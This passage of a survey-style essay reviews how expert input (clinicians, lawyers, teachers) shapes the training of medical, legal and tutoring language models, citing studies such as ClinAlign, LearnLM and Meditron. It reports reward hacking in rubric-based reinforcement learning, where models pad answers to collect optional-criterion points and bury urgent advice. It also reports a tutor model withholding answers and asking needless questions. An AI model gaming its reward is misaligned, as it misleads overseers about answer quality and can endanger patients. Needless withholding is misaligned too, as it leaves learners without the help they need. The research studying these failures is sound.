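The comparison by Savage and colleagues suggests that rejected answers help most when a task needs judgement. On open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment, Llama 3 was right 7% of the time before training, 28% after supervised fine-tuning and 36% after direct preference optimisation was added. For Mistral 7B, the other model they tested, the figures were 22%, 33% and 40%. Both models also wrote slightly better summaries after preference optimisation. Results were mixed for rating the urgency of patients' messages. Llama 3's F1 score went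 from 0.81 to 0.79 and then 0.91, while Mistral's fell from 0.88 to 0.87 and then 0.85.

All the training sets had fewer than 5,000 examples, a realistic number for a single hospital. Preference tuning took two to four times as much computing time as supervised fine-tuning. No clinician in the study chose between two full answers. The rejected answers on diagnosis and treatment were wrong options picked at random from the original examination. GPT-4 graded the summaries, although it had also written the preferred ones. The study is good evidence that a model learns from seeing a wrong answer beside a right one, but it provides little evidence about the value of experts' choices.

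### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric allows experts to record the reasons that a choice leaves out. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a signal for reinforcement learning. For an answer to a question with k criteria, the reward is:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 if a model judge finds that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not, and each w is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding a particular mistake 0.9. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark out of 10. That version did somewhat better overall, but it is harder to see why an answer got its mark.

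To find out whether experts need to write the rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
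| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics were no better than those a model wrote when given a good answer to work from. The model's rubrics were less useful when it had no such answer. Experts may therefore not need to write the criteria themselves, provided that the rubrics draw on their knowledge in some other way.

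Models still write weaker rubrics when they have only the question. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general intent of physicians' rubrics but missed many of the detailed clinical criteria, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helped modestly. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then add and remove criteria. Scores from these rubrics agreed with scores from expert-written ones 9% better than the best rival method's scores did. Generating rubrics this way is much cheaper, but developers still need some expert-written rubrics to check the others against.

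### ClinAlign: 111 physicians and 7,034 cases

*ClinAlign* describes a large-scale effort in which physicians corrected a model's rubrics. Lyu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Ant Group, began with 103,575 questions from public collections in which ordinary users had chosen between two chatbots' answers. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones.

Three physicians then chose the better answer in each pair. All three agreed in 55.2% of cases, which implies that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. Chance alone would produce unanimous choices in 25% of cases, and the physicians' kappa was 0.47, which is moderate. Each physician's choices matched the original users' only 60% to 64% of the time. Doctors and the public therefore seem to want different things from a medical answer, but doctors also differ a good deal among themselves. When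 the physicians disagreed, the researchers used the majority choice.

GPT-5.1 read both answers and the physicians' choice, then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked criteria that were wrong, unclear or missing, and a second checked the revised rubric. If they disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round, and none needed more than three.

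The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the project at $24 an hour, or about $15,000 in total. Each case took 5.4 minutes and cost only $2.16. If the total covers the three choices as well as both reviews, each of the five steps took about a minute on average. A physician can spot an obvious mistake in that time, but can hardly weigh two long answers and 20 criteria carefully.

The researchers also wanted guidance for questions that no physician had seen. With physicians' help, they sorted the rubrics by how urgent the problem was, how much information was missing, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 kinds of task the user wanted. Physicians added one of those kinds, advice before and after procedures, because the model had largely overlooked it. Software grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the results until they agreed.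 This produced 119 principles. Under one of them, when a problem might be urgent but key details are missing, the answer should explain calmly that it could be serious, then tell the user in order what to stop doing, what to watch for, and when and where to get help.

For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the principles that apply and turns them into a rubric. The team did this for 16,872 more questions without asking physicians to check the rubrics.

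### What the doctors added

Lyu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each kind of rubric, so readers can separate the effect of the doctors' edits from that of the drafts. The safety score comes from LLMEval-Med, a test based on health records and expert-written scenarios.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
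| Machine-drafted rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics with doctors' edits | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, the model gained 17.7 points with the doctors' rubrics, of which 16.0 came from the machine's drafts. The doctors' edits made more difference to the overall score, which rose 6.3 points with the drafts and another 4.1 with the edits. The edits also raised the medical reasoning score, which the drafts had not improved, from 39.2 to 46.1, but the safety and ethics score fell by 3.6 points.

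Lyu and colleagues say the edits made the model more consistent about safety-critical behaviour, such as sending patients for urgent care. The fall in the safety score does not support this, although it is small and the results are reported without margins of error. Perhaps doctors replaced general warnings with more specific clinical criteria and the safety test rewards general ones, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

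The comparison also understates what the doctors contributed, because even the machine-drafted rubrics started from the doctors' choices between answers. Measuring their whole contribution would have required another set of rubrics drafted from the ordinary users' choices. But correcting individual rubrics brought only a modest gain once a strong model had been told which answer the doctors preferred.

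Applying the principles to more questions helped at least as much as editing the rubrics on most measures. In a separate test with a fixed amount of computing, training once or twice on many questions worked better than training repeatedly on a few. Training on the full set raised a larger model's score on HealthBench Hard from 15.0 to 33.4, just short of the 34.7 scored by Baichuan-M2, a model of about the same size. A hospital with only a few hundred hours of its doctors' time might do better to have them agree on principles than edit thousands of rubrics.

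### How models exploit rubrics

A model trained on a rubric may learn to earn points in ways its developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In a simple example from *RubricArmor* (2026), a model-written rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital city, so an answer that names it but gets another fact wrong still earns full reward.

The judge can also make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and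 21%. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing, so small differences in their table may partly reflect how well each model's answers suited that judge.

A better judge does not make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the stronger judge, models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

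*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the damage to how the points are added up. Gunjal and colleagues gave each essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and each optional one a weight of 0.3. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and four optional ones. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, while one that omits the ambulance but meets all four optional criteria scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55. The model has already learned to give the optional advice, so it can earn those points easily.

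In the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1 after this kind of training. But its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the team had kept out of the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria.

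The team then grouped related criteria and gave an answer credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. They also added a condition to each group that would cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The two scores rose to 35.0 and 36.8, both better than with ordinary rubric training, though the second was still well below the untrained model's. A model judged all these answers, so clinicians might see a smaller or larger loss.

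*ClinAlign* also added up points, but its training usually stopped after about 20 steps, compared with 300 in this experiment, so the model had less opportunity to exploit the rubrics. Its developers did not report a test like the one that revealed the problem here. Because the ordinary score in this experiment went up while the answers got worse, a hospital may benefit from having doctors write some criteria that the developers never use in training.

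### Principles supplied when the model answers

The last option is to give the model the relevant norms each time it answers, without changing its weights. *Align on the Fly* did this with its collection of Chinese laws and professional rules. Software converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the rules whose numbers are most similar, and puts them in the prompt. If a legal question mentions a province, the software searches only national law and that province's law.

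GPT-4's accuracy on 411 multiple-choice questions about law rose from 84.4% to 94.7% when it was given rules found by a search, and to 97.8% when the researchers supplied exactly the right rule. GPT-4 had written these questions from the rules in the collection, so they suited the method unusually well. On questions from China's national judicial examination, the gain was smaller, from 57.2% to 62.3%, and two of the weaker models did worse with the rules than without them. On questions about professional conduct, GPT-4 already scored 96.6% without the rules, which left little room for improvement.

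These tests measure whether a model can choose the right option when it has the rule, but not whether it would behave properly with a client who had not asked about the rule, such as the employer who wants to dismiss someone.

The 119 principles from *ClinAlign* come closer to guiding conduct. A model can classify the user's question, look up the matching principles, turn them into criteria and revise its draft to meet them. This improved several models' scores on HealthBench Hard without extra training. Repeating the process helped further, but the benefit levelled off after a few rounds. Each round also takes more computing time and makes the user wait longer, whereas a trained model can answer without these extra rounds.

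Doctors can easily read and change written principles, as they can a system prompt. If a guideline changes, they can edit a sentence, while a model that learned the old guideline from thousands of examples needs more training. But the method depends on the software finding the right principle. If it classifies an emergency as a routine question, the model may follow advice meant for routine questions. Experts also have to put the norm into words, which is hardest for unwritten standards.

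## Ways of involving the people who will use the model

The 111 physicians who corrected rubrics for *ClinAlign* were hired experts, paid to work on cases the researchers had chosen, whether or not they would ever use the finished model. The physicians who worked with Nagar and colleagues were future users, since their own hospital wanted the drafts. Both groups know medicine, but hired experts usually answer the question the developers ask, such as which of two replies is better. Future users can object that it is the wrong question, perhaps because their ward needs shorter discharge notes more than help with diagnosis.

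In law, education and careers advice, the person using a chatbot is often a client rather than a professional. Even if only teenagers use a careers chatbot, its behaviour matters to their adviser, because they may bring its answers to their next appointment. Such a chatbot affects at least two groups, and asking one does not reveal what the other wants.

### Four degrees of involvement

How much people can change depends on what the developers ask them to do.

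| Degree | What the users do | What they can change | What the developers still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Describe their work and react to ideas | The choice of task, and the problems that developers know about | Whether to act on any of it |
| Rating answers | Score answers or choose between them | How the model answers questions like those they saw | Which questions and answers to show |
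| Writing the criteria | Say what a good answer must do | The standard itself | How to turn it into training, and how much weight each part gets |
| Deciding on release | Accept or refuse the finished model | Whether anyone uses it, and for what | What to build next |

Consultation is the easiest form of involvement to arrange, but also the easiest for developers to ignore. Ratings can change the model's weights directly if developers use them for preference tuning, but raters choose only among the answers they see. If none of those answers includes a question about a patient's allergies, the ratings will not train the model to include one.

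People who write the criteria can ask for behaviour that no model has shown yet. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes 19 online workshops, run by OpenAI with outside researchers, in which nine American experts in clinical mental health drafted policies for how a model should respond to mental health questions. These experts had considerable influence over the standard, although the model's main users would be the public. A project can therefore involve hired or invited experts deeply while involving future users only slightly.

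Corrections like those in Nagar and colleagues' project can also come too late to shape the model. *Participatory Design with Domain Experts* (Wilson, Brazier and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that AI developers often undervalue professionals by treating them as a means of collecting data.

None of this shows that involving users makes a model better. To test that, developers would have to build two versions from the same starting model with the same time and money, involving future users in only one. Judges would then compare the two on real work without knowing which was which.

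### The case for asking them, and the objections

One argument for involving future users is that they know the setting. A doctor knows which parts of a note her colleagues actually read, and a teacher knows how a bored class reacts to a long explanation. Outsiders could learn this only if they knew to ask. The other argument is that future users bear the consequences. A hired expert who approves a bad criterion probably never hears about it again, while a doctor who uses the model has to correct its drafts every day and answer for the mistakes she misses.

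Clients often have more to lose than professionals, which weakens the argument about consequences. If a chatbot gives bad advice about an eviction, the tenant could lose her home. These higher stakes are a reason to involve clients too, even though they may know less about what the professional is trying to achieve.

Professionals are busy but can find some time to take part. The careers staff in Wilson and colleagues' study gave at most three hours each, at times that suited them, and 20 of the 23 who completed the first questionnaire also completed the last. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), legal experts each gave about an hour in return for a $100 gift card. An hour is enough to explain what is wrong with an answer but hardly enough to design a training set.

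Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. Cheong and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and personal networks, and found that the experts who used AI more often were more open to detailed, tailored answers. With only 20 participants, this is a rough result, but it suggests that a panel of enthusiasts would write more permissive rules than a panel of sceptics. Developers should at least record how much each participant uses AI and invite some people who don't use it.

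People who are new to a technology may not know what to ask of it. Wilson and colleagues began their study before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they gave the panel a short introduction to chatbots and did not ask about general-purpose models. Opinions formed that early could be badly out of date, although the purpose of a careers interview has probably changed much less.

Professionals also have a stake in the outcome. Eighteen of the 20 careers staff agreed that a chatbot should add to existing services and never replace any part of them. This rule protects young people with poor internet access, as well as jobs.

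I don't think these objections justify leaving future users out.

Hired experts are often busy and self-selected too, and they have an interest in being hired again. The objections count more against letting any one group decide alone, especially about release.

### Careers advice: three rounds of questionnaires

Wilson and colleagues worked with a publicly funded national careers service in Scotland that wanted to add a chatbot to its services for young people. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires and sees the results of each one before answering the next. Panel members stay anonymous, so a junior adviser can contradict a senior manager, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment. The aim is to build a consensus by revising statements in light of the members' reasons.

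In the first round, the panel read four short stories about a young person using a chatbot to find services, explore careers information, do a classroom activity or write a personal statement. Each story mixed good and bad design. The panel rated the likely effects on a five-point scale and added comments. They saw some use for all four chatbots, but preferred the ones that dealt with services and information.

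For the second round, the researchers picked 50 short quotations from those comments and asked the panel to rate them, this time with no neutral option. The advisers in effect debated one another in their own words, although the researchers chose the quotations.

The researchers then wrote 16 requirements based on the results. In the third round, the panel agreed or disagreed with each. A requirement passed if no more than one person disagreed and nobody raised a serious objection. Ten passed, three needed clearer wording and three failed.

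The main requirement was that the chatbot help young people navigate information in a way that encourages curiosity and exploration. Developers working alone might well have measured accuracy or satisfaction instead. The chatbot also had to offer a broad enough range of options, make its limits clear, and mention other sources of support before giving an answer that might overwhelm someone.

The panel found it much harder to agree on what the chatbot should do when a young person needs more help than it can give but keeps talking to it after it has suggested an adviser. Eleven members thought the chatbot should list the other sources of support again and end the conversation, and nine disagreed. Experienced professionals can evidently share an aim and still differ about what to do when a client refuses a referral. A model trained on the majority view would learn a rule that nearly half the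 panel rejected.

No young people sat on the panel. Wilson and colleagues argue that young people are unlikely to know what careers support is meant to achieve, and that its effects may not appear for years. That is a fair reason to have professionals set the aims, but two of the ten agreed requirements were to test the chatbot with young people, which the researchers planned to do next. They had not yet built a chatbot, so the study measures agreement among advisers, not the effect of involving them.

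### Law: arguing from cases

Cheong and colleagues wanted to know when a general-purpose chatbot should give legal advice to the public. Broad principles such as "avoid harm" are easy to agree on but give developers little guidance, so the researchers used specific cases, much as law schools do. They collected 33 realistic questions about matters such as family disputes, housing, employment and criminal procedure, partly from a legal advice forum on Reddit.

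In August 2023, 20 practising lawyers, legal academics, students and researchers, most of them American, took part in seven small workshops. Each workshop used 20 of the cases and seven possible kinds of response, ranging from a warning or a refusal to a recommended course of action. Participants each picked a few cases, chose or wrote the response they preferred, and noted what had influenced them. They then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

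The researchers sorted what the experts had considered into 25 factors in four groups:

- the user, including where they live, what help they can afford and how reliable their account is
- the question, including which facts are missing and what sort of answer the user wants
- the AI system, including its accuracy and whether the conversation is confidential
- the effects on the user and on other people

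Confidentiality is a good example of what professionals can add. The law generally protects what a client tells a lawyer, but a court can order a chatbot company to hand over a user's conversations. Someone who confesses to a chatbot while asking for help may therefore create evidence that the other side can use.

Most participants wanted the chatbot to give legal information but not an opinion on the user's own case. It could say that drunk driving is illegal, for instance, but not whether falling asleep in a parked car after drinking would count. Several suggested that it should ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. One replied that narrowing down the facts this way already made the AI "become your lawyer".

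Beyond that general preference, the experts agreed on little about how a chatbot should respond. The framework lists what developers should consider but not how to weigh it, so they would need much more detailed criteria to train a model on it. The researchers did not build a model, compare two versions of one or involve the public, who may want something different. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), lay people favoured a language model's advice even though they could tell it from a lawyer's.

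Chatbots have since moved away from what most of these experts wanted. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 with conversations based on 65 court cases about people who had practised law without a licence. A language model classified 58.4% of the responses as advice that only a lawyer may give, and newer models gave such advice more often. The exact percentage is uncertain because the classifications matched the researchers' own only moderately well (a kappa of about 0.6).

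A company's own policy may strongly affect how often its models give specific legal advice. Under Anthropic's 2023 principles, its models were to avoid seeming to give such advice, and the company dropped that rule in 2026. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave specific legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways.

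Four attorneys also read some of the conversations, and one of their main complaints was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. Experts at the 2023 workshops had raised the same point. OpenAI funded those workshops through a grant programme, yet its models had the highest average rate of legal advice of any company in the audit, at 76.1%. That does not prove OpenAI ignored the experts, since they had not agreed on a policy for it to adopt. But they had no say over release, and nothing obliged a company to follow their advice.

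### Medical students as users and co-designers

*Co-Designing a Chatbot for Culturally Competent Clinical Communication* (Radovanović and Li, 2025) describes a chatbot designed with the help of students from the group that would use it. The chatbot plays a patient, such as a transgender person with a urinary infection or someone who speaks little English and has no interpreter, and then grades how the student handled the conversation. It is specialised through detailed prompts and runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

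A medical educator, a machine learning specialist and medical students developed the scenarios and revised each one until everyone was satisfied. The students also helped turn an academic model of cultural competence into the guide the chatbot uses for grading. But the educator and the machine learning specialist decided when the chatbot was ready for release.

The pilot at a British medical school produced 29 complete conversations. Students liked practising sensitive conversations without an audience, and found the detailed feedback useful. They also found it repetitive, and many thought it criticised them too often for leaving out historical context, which they could hardly discuss in a short, routine consultation.

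The printed grading guide supports the students' objections, which might otherwise be put down to a dislike of being criticised. Much of it describes how people should behave in a debate, including stating their own cultural biases at the start of an argument. It also recommends eye contact and nodding, which are impossible in a text chat. Students had helped with the guide, but the problem became obvious only when students used the chatbot. Involving a few users early therefore doesn't replace testing with more of them later.

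Radovanović and Li present the work as an early reflection and did not test a version designed without students. The chatbot's own grades cannot substitute for that test, because they depend on the guide that the students were questioning.

### LearnLM: teachers' criteria and teachers' examples

Google's LearnLM project used educators' judgement in training the model as well as in setting the criteria. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes British workshops with 60 learners, mainly university students, and 34 educators, mainly secondary school teachers of science and mathematics. The learners already used AI and were happy to work around its faults. The educators worried more about cheating, invented facts and long replies that would overload a pupil.

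Further interviews with educators produced principles such as not giving away solutions too early. Teachers then helped turn these principles into a rubric covering active learning, how much a learner has to take in at once, reflection on one's own thinking, curiosity, and adapting to the learner. They also helped write a small set of model conversations for supervised fine-tuning. Language models generated much of the other training data. Jurenka and colleagues found that the examples with more human input mainly taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the more synthetic ones helped with substance, such as identifying mistakes.

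The team compared this first model with the general-purpose Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt. Educators preferred the tuned model on four of five overall questions, with no difference on accuracy. Ratings from learners who had used one of the two tutors differed significantly on only one of seven questions, about their confidence in applying what they had learned. The team also used feedback to make the model give answers more readily, because earlier versions had frustrated people with unnecessary questions, the same problem the pupil stuck on an equation had.

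By the end of 2024, schools and education companies had persuaded Google's LearnLM team that no single definition of good teaching would suit everyone. The team therefore trained the model in *LearnLM* (2024) to follow whatever teaching instructions it received. Each training conversation began with a different description of how the tutor should behave, and raters judged how well the answers followed it. A teacher could then choose a teaching approach by describing it in the prompt.

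The team tested this version against its starting model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without labelling either one. Experienced tutors played learners, and other experts read the conversations. The readers preferred LearnLM, with an average preference strength of 13%, but the tutors had no substantial preference. Holding back an answer may appeal more to someone assessing the teaching than to someone who wants help. One participant complained that LearnLM was too reluctant to give answers even when a student clearly needed them.

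This comparison isolates the effect of the added teaching data better than anything else in these four projects. But it can't separate the effect of involving teachers from the effect of adding more data, because the team did not train another version on a similar amount of data produced without teachers.

### A classroom trial with a tutor checking every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team and the education company Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong, some received a written hint and others a chat with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The 17 tutors reviewed each LearnLM message and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

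They approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no changes or only a character or two changed, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The pupils' results were as follows:

| Support | Corrected the original mistake | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

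Supervised LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4). The trial is much stronger evidence that supervised LearnLM was about as good as a human tutor than that it was better.

The tutors' edits also show what their knowledge of the setting added. About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Another fifth changed the tone. Developers could use such edits for preference tuning, with the tutor's message as the chosen answer and LearnLM's draft as the rejected one.

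The trial did not include an ordinary Gemini model with the same prompt and supervision, so it cannot show how much of the result came from LearnLM's special training, let alone how much came from the educators who had shaped it.

### From a specialised model back to a general one

Google soon stopped keeping LearnLM separate and mixed the teaching data into Gemini's own training. Its team had concluded that tuning a model for each educational use cost too much and was hard to maintain while the underlying models kept improving. Mixing in the data also helped to prevent the model from forgetting other skills. Some of the data went into Gemini 2.0 in 2024, and the report on the classroom trial advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators who did not know which model was which praised Gemini 2.5 Pro for behaving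 like a good human tutor, although the published comments are only a selection.

A school that tests a specialised tutoring model against Gemini may find little difference because educators have already helped to shape both, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Teachers who use Gemini can influence how it teaches by writing its instructions, but Google decides what goes into the next version.

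## Meditron: a medical model shaped by clinicians

Meditron is a family of open-weight medical models from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where the medical doctor Mary-Anne Hartley directs the laboratory that makes them. Google folded its teaching data into Gemini, but Meditron's developers have kept building separate medical models, each time starting from newer models. Clinicians have helped throughout, first by testing the early models, then by choosing between answers to train a later one for their own hospital, and now by rewriting the prompts used to produce the newest ones' training data.

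### From Llama 2 to Meditron-3

The first Meditron models appeared in 2023, and the larger one, with 70 billion weights, started from Meta's Llama 2. *MEDITRON* (Chen, Romanou et al., 2024) describes how the team continued pretraining on biomedical literature and clinical guidelines. The team also worked with physicians to write difficult questions, and sixteen independent physicians rated the larger model's answers on 17 measures, including accuracy, safety and fairness. They found the answers highly aligned on every measure, though Llama 2 might have earned good ratings too.

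Meditron-3 started from the newer Llama 3.1. According to the *Meditron3 8B* model card, its training data included guidelines, medical articles, synthetic conversations about possible diagnoses, and exam questions that a language model had expanded. The developers also mixed in general text, a common way to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. This training did not make the models safer in Nakao and Takemoto's robot test.

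The project has always aimed to serve places with few doctors. In the master's thesis *Expanding the Meditron Protocol*, Boisson points out that most medical AI for such places does one job, such as reading X-rays, while Meditron is meant to offer general medical knowledge. This aim explains some of the changes clinicians later requested from the developers.

### How MOOVE works

Clinicians judge Meditron and other models on a platform called MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation). A clinician writes a short, invented case that is hard for a chatbot, often because it contains a trap. The case might describe a feverish child whose parents want antibiotics, and mention only in passing that the family has just returned from a country with malaria. Two models answer the case, and clinicians compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. They say which answer is better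 and rate both on criteria such as accuracy, harmlessness and fit with the clinical setting.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale for these ratings. A strong answer gets +2, a good one with minor problems +1, and a mixed one 0. An answer that could mislead or leaves out something important gets −1, and a dangerous or seriously misleading one gets −2. The ratings therefore record how bad the losing answer was, which ordinary preference tuning ignores.

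Clinicians on MOOVE also have more control than most raters because they write the questions. A paediatrician who suspects that chatbots recommend adult doses for children can write a case to test this, even if the developers never thought of the problem.

When Elhassan and colleagues analysed the platform's data, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries had made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models. Each specialty chose models that suited its own work, so the models were not all tested on the same cases, which makes the overall results hard to interpret. A Meditron model built from Llama 3.3 ranked above Llama 3.3 itself in clinicians' choices, but 14.8% of its harmlessness ratings were −1 or lower, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3. The medical training may have made the Meditron model less safe, or it may have been given harder cases. Elhassan and colleagues warn against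 treating clinicians' preferences as a measure of safety.

### A hospital trains a model on its own clinicians' judgement

Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV) used MOOVE to adapt a 70-billion-parameter Meditron model to its clinicians' expectations. According to CHUV, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases and contributed over 12,500 evaluations, an average of about 15 cases and 52 evaluations each. In *Keeping humans in the loop*, a 2026 talk about the project, Carra gave lower figures of 231 experts, 3,394 cases and more than 10,000 evaluations. The two accounts may come from different stages of the project, or the researchers may have excluded some contributions from their analysis.

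This is one of the clearest examples of clinicians helping to train a model for their own hospital. CHUV reports that the new model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV, did significantly better than its base version on 11 measures, including safety, fairness, clarity and relevance to the context, and that it performed about as well as leading proprietary systems.

CHUV does not give the size of these improvements, name the proprietary systems or explain who judged the answers. If the clinicians who supplied the training data also judged the finished model, the result would show that it had learned their preferences. Clinicians who had not taken part would also need to judge it, preferably on new cases from the same hospital.

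Carra also concluded that involving experts builds their trust in a model while keeping them vigilant. This would be an important finding, since people who help to build something may become less critical of it. But the conclusion needs strong evidence, and the study was still under review at the time of the talk. A questionnaire could measure trust, but to test vigilance, researchers would have to give some of the model's wrong answers to clinicians who had helped to train it and to colleagues who had not, then compare how many each group caught.

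Carra listed five reasons for a hospital to have its own aligned model: protecting patients' data, adapting to the local context, controlling how the model changes, connecting it to patient records, and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Only adapting to the local context clearly requires training on clinicians' judgement, and retrieval and a good prompt might provide much of that benefit without it.

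A hospital can get most of the other benefits by running a general-purpose model on its own machines, as Hokkaido University Hospital does. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that did this with Qwen3-235B, giving it access to patient records, local documents and medical literature. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the service to all its clinicians, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, mainly to find information and get help with documentation.

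Heavy use does not show that the answers were good, or as good as a model trained on the clinicians' judgement would have given. Yuksel also found that users gave less feedback once the service became routine. A hospital that wants to train a model on its clinicians' judgement will therefore probably need to organise the work, as CHUV did, instead of relying on comments people leave while busy.

### MeditronFO: what four clinicians changed

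The newest Meditron models belong to the MeditronFO project ("FO" stands for "fully open"). Most open medical models are released with their weights but not all of their data and code. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, published all three and started from five models whose developers had done the same. The largest is Apertus-70B, which EPFL developed with ETH Zurich. The team also trained Gemma 3 27B, whose training data is not public, to compare the result with MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of the same model.

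The training set has 533,888 examples from four sources:

| Part of the training set | Examples | Where the questions came from |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 195,538 | Existing medical exams and question collections |
| New exam-style questions | 184,540 | A model imitating the public questions |
| Guideline questions | 129,767 | A model given the text of clinical guidelines |
| New difficult cases | 24,043 | A model imitating clinicians' MOOVE cases |

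OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose open-weight model, wrote the new questions, as well as the answers in all four parts. For multiple-choice questions, it had eight attempts to reach the answer in the key, and the team discarded the roughly 8% of questions where it never did. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so no similar check filtered out bad answers to them.

Before generating the final questions, the team showed draft prompts and sample questions to four clinicians, whose experience included surgery, paediatrics, primary care and humanitarian work, and asked them to rewrite the prompts. One draft prompt told the model to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments". The clinicians narrowed this instruction because the word "outdated" could cause problems where resources are scarce. A rural clinic that cannot obtain a recommended drug, for instance, may have to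 rely on an older one.

The clinicians also had the prompts ask for more detail about the patient's circumstances and how the illness had developed, and the final versions ask for a clear timeline and travel history. The draft prompts had required both questions and answers to be based on evidence. The panel limited this requirement to answers, which makes sense because a worried patient's question may be based on a mistake. In response to the panel's review, the team also removed US-centred phrasing and excluded low-quality guideline sources.

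These are good examples of unwritten professional knowledge that developers without clinical experience could easily have missed. But changing the prompts could not remove every bias in the sources. About half of the 14,192 documents that the team counts as guidelines came from Drugs.com, a website about medicines. The World Health Organization and the Red Cross together supplied 272 (about 2%).

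One clinician also checked 60 examples from an earlier version of the training set and rejected 10. Four of the 60 contained an unsafe recommendation. The team changed its process to prevent the kinds of error the clinician found, then had two language models check 200 examples from each part of the new set. The models flagged about 10% to 12% of the examples, adjusted for the size of each part. The true error rate could be higher, because each model had found only three of the six factual errors in the clinician's 60 examples.

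### What the new training did

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared each finished model with its starting model. The table shows scores on HealthBench, the same scores adjusted for answer length, and accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Starting model | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 39.4 → 49.3 | 35.7 → 40.3 | 63.4 → 42.9 |
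| OLMo-2-32B | 26.6 → 41.6 | 28.3 → 37.4 | 69.3 → 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.4 → 56.2 | 47.3 → 45.9 | 74.7 → 54.7 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 39.9 → 43.5 | 39.3 → 36.0 | 71.2 → 65.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 18.7 → 34.0 | 21.2 → 29.1 | 59.2 → 41.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 26.0 → 42.1 | 27.0 → 33.2 | 70.1 → 38.6 |

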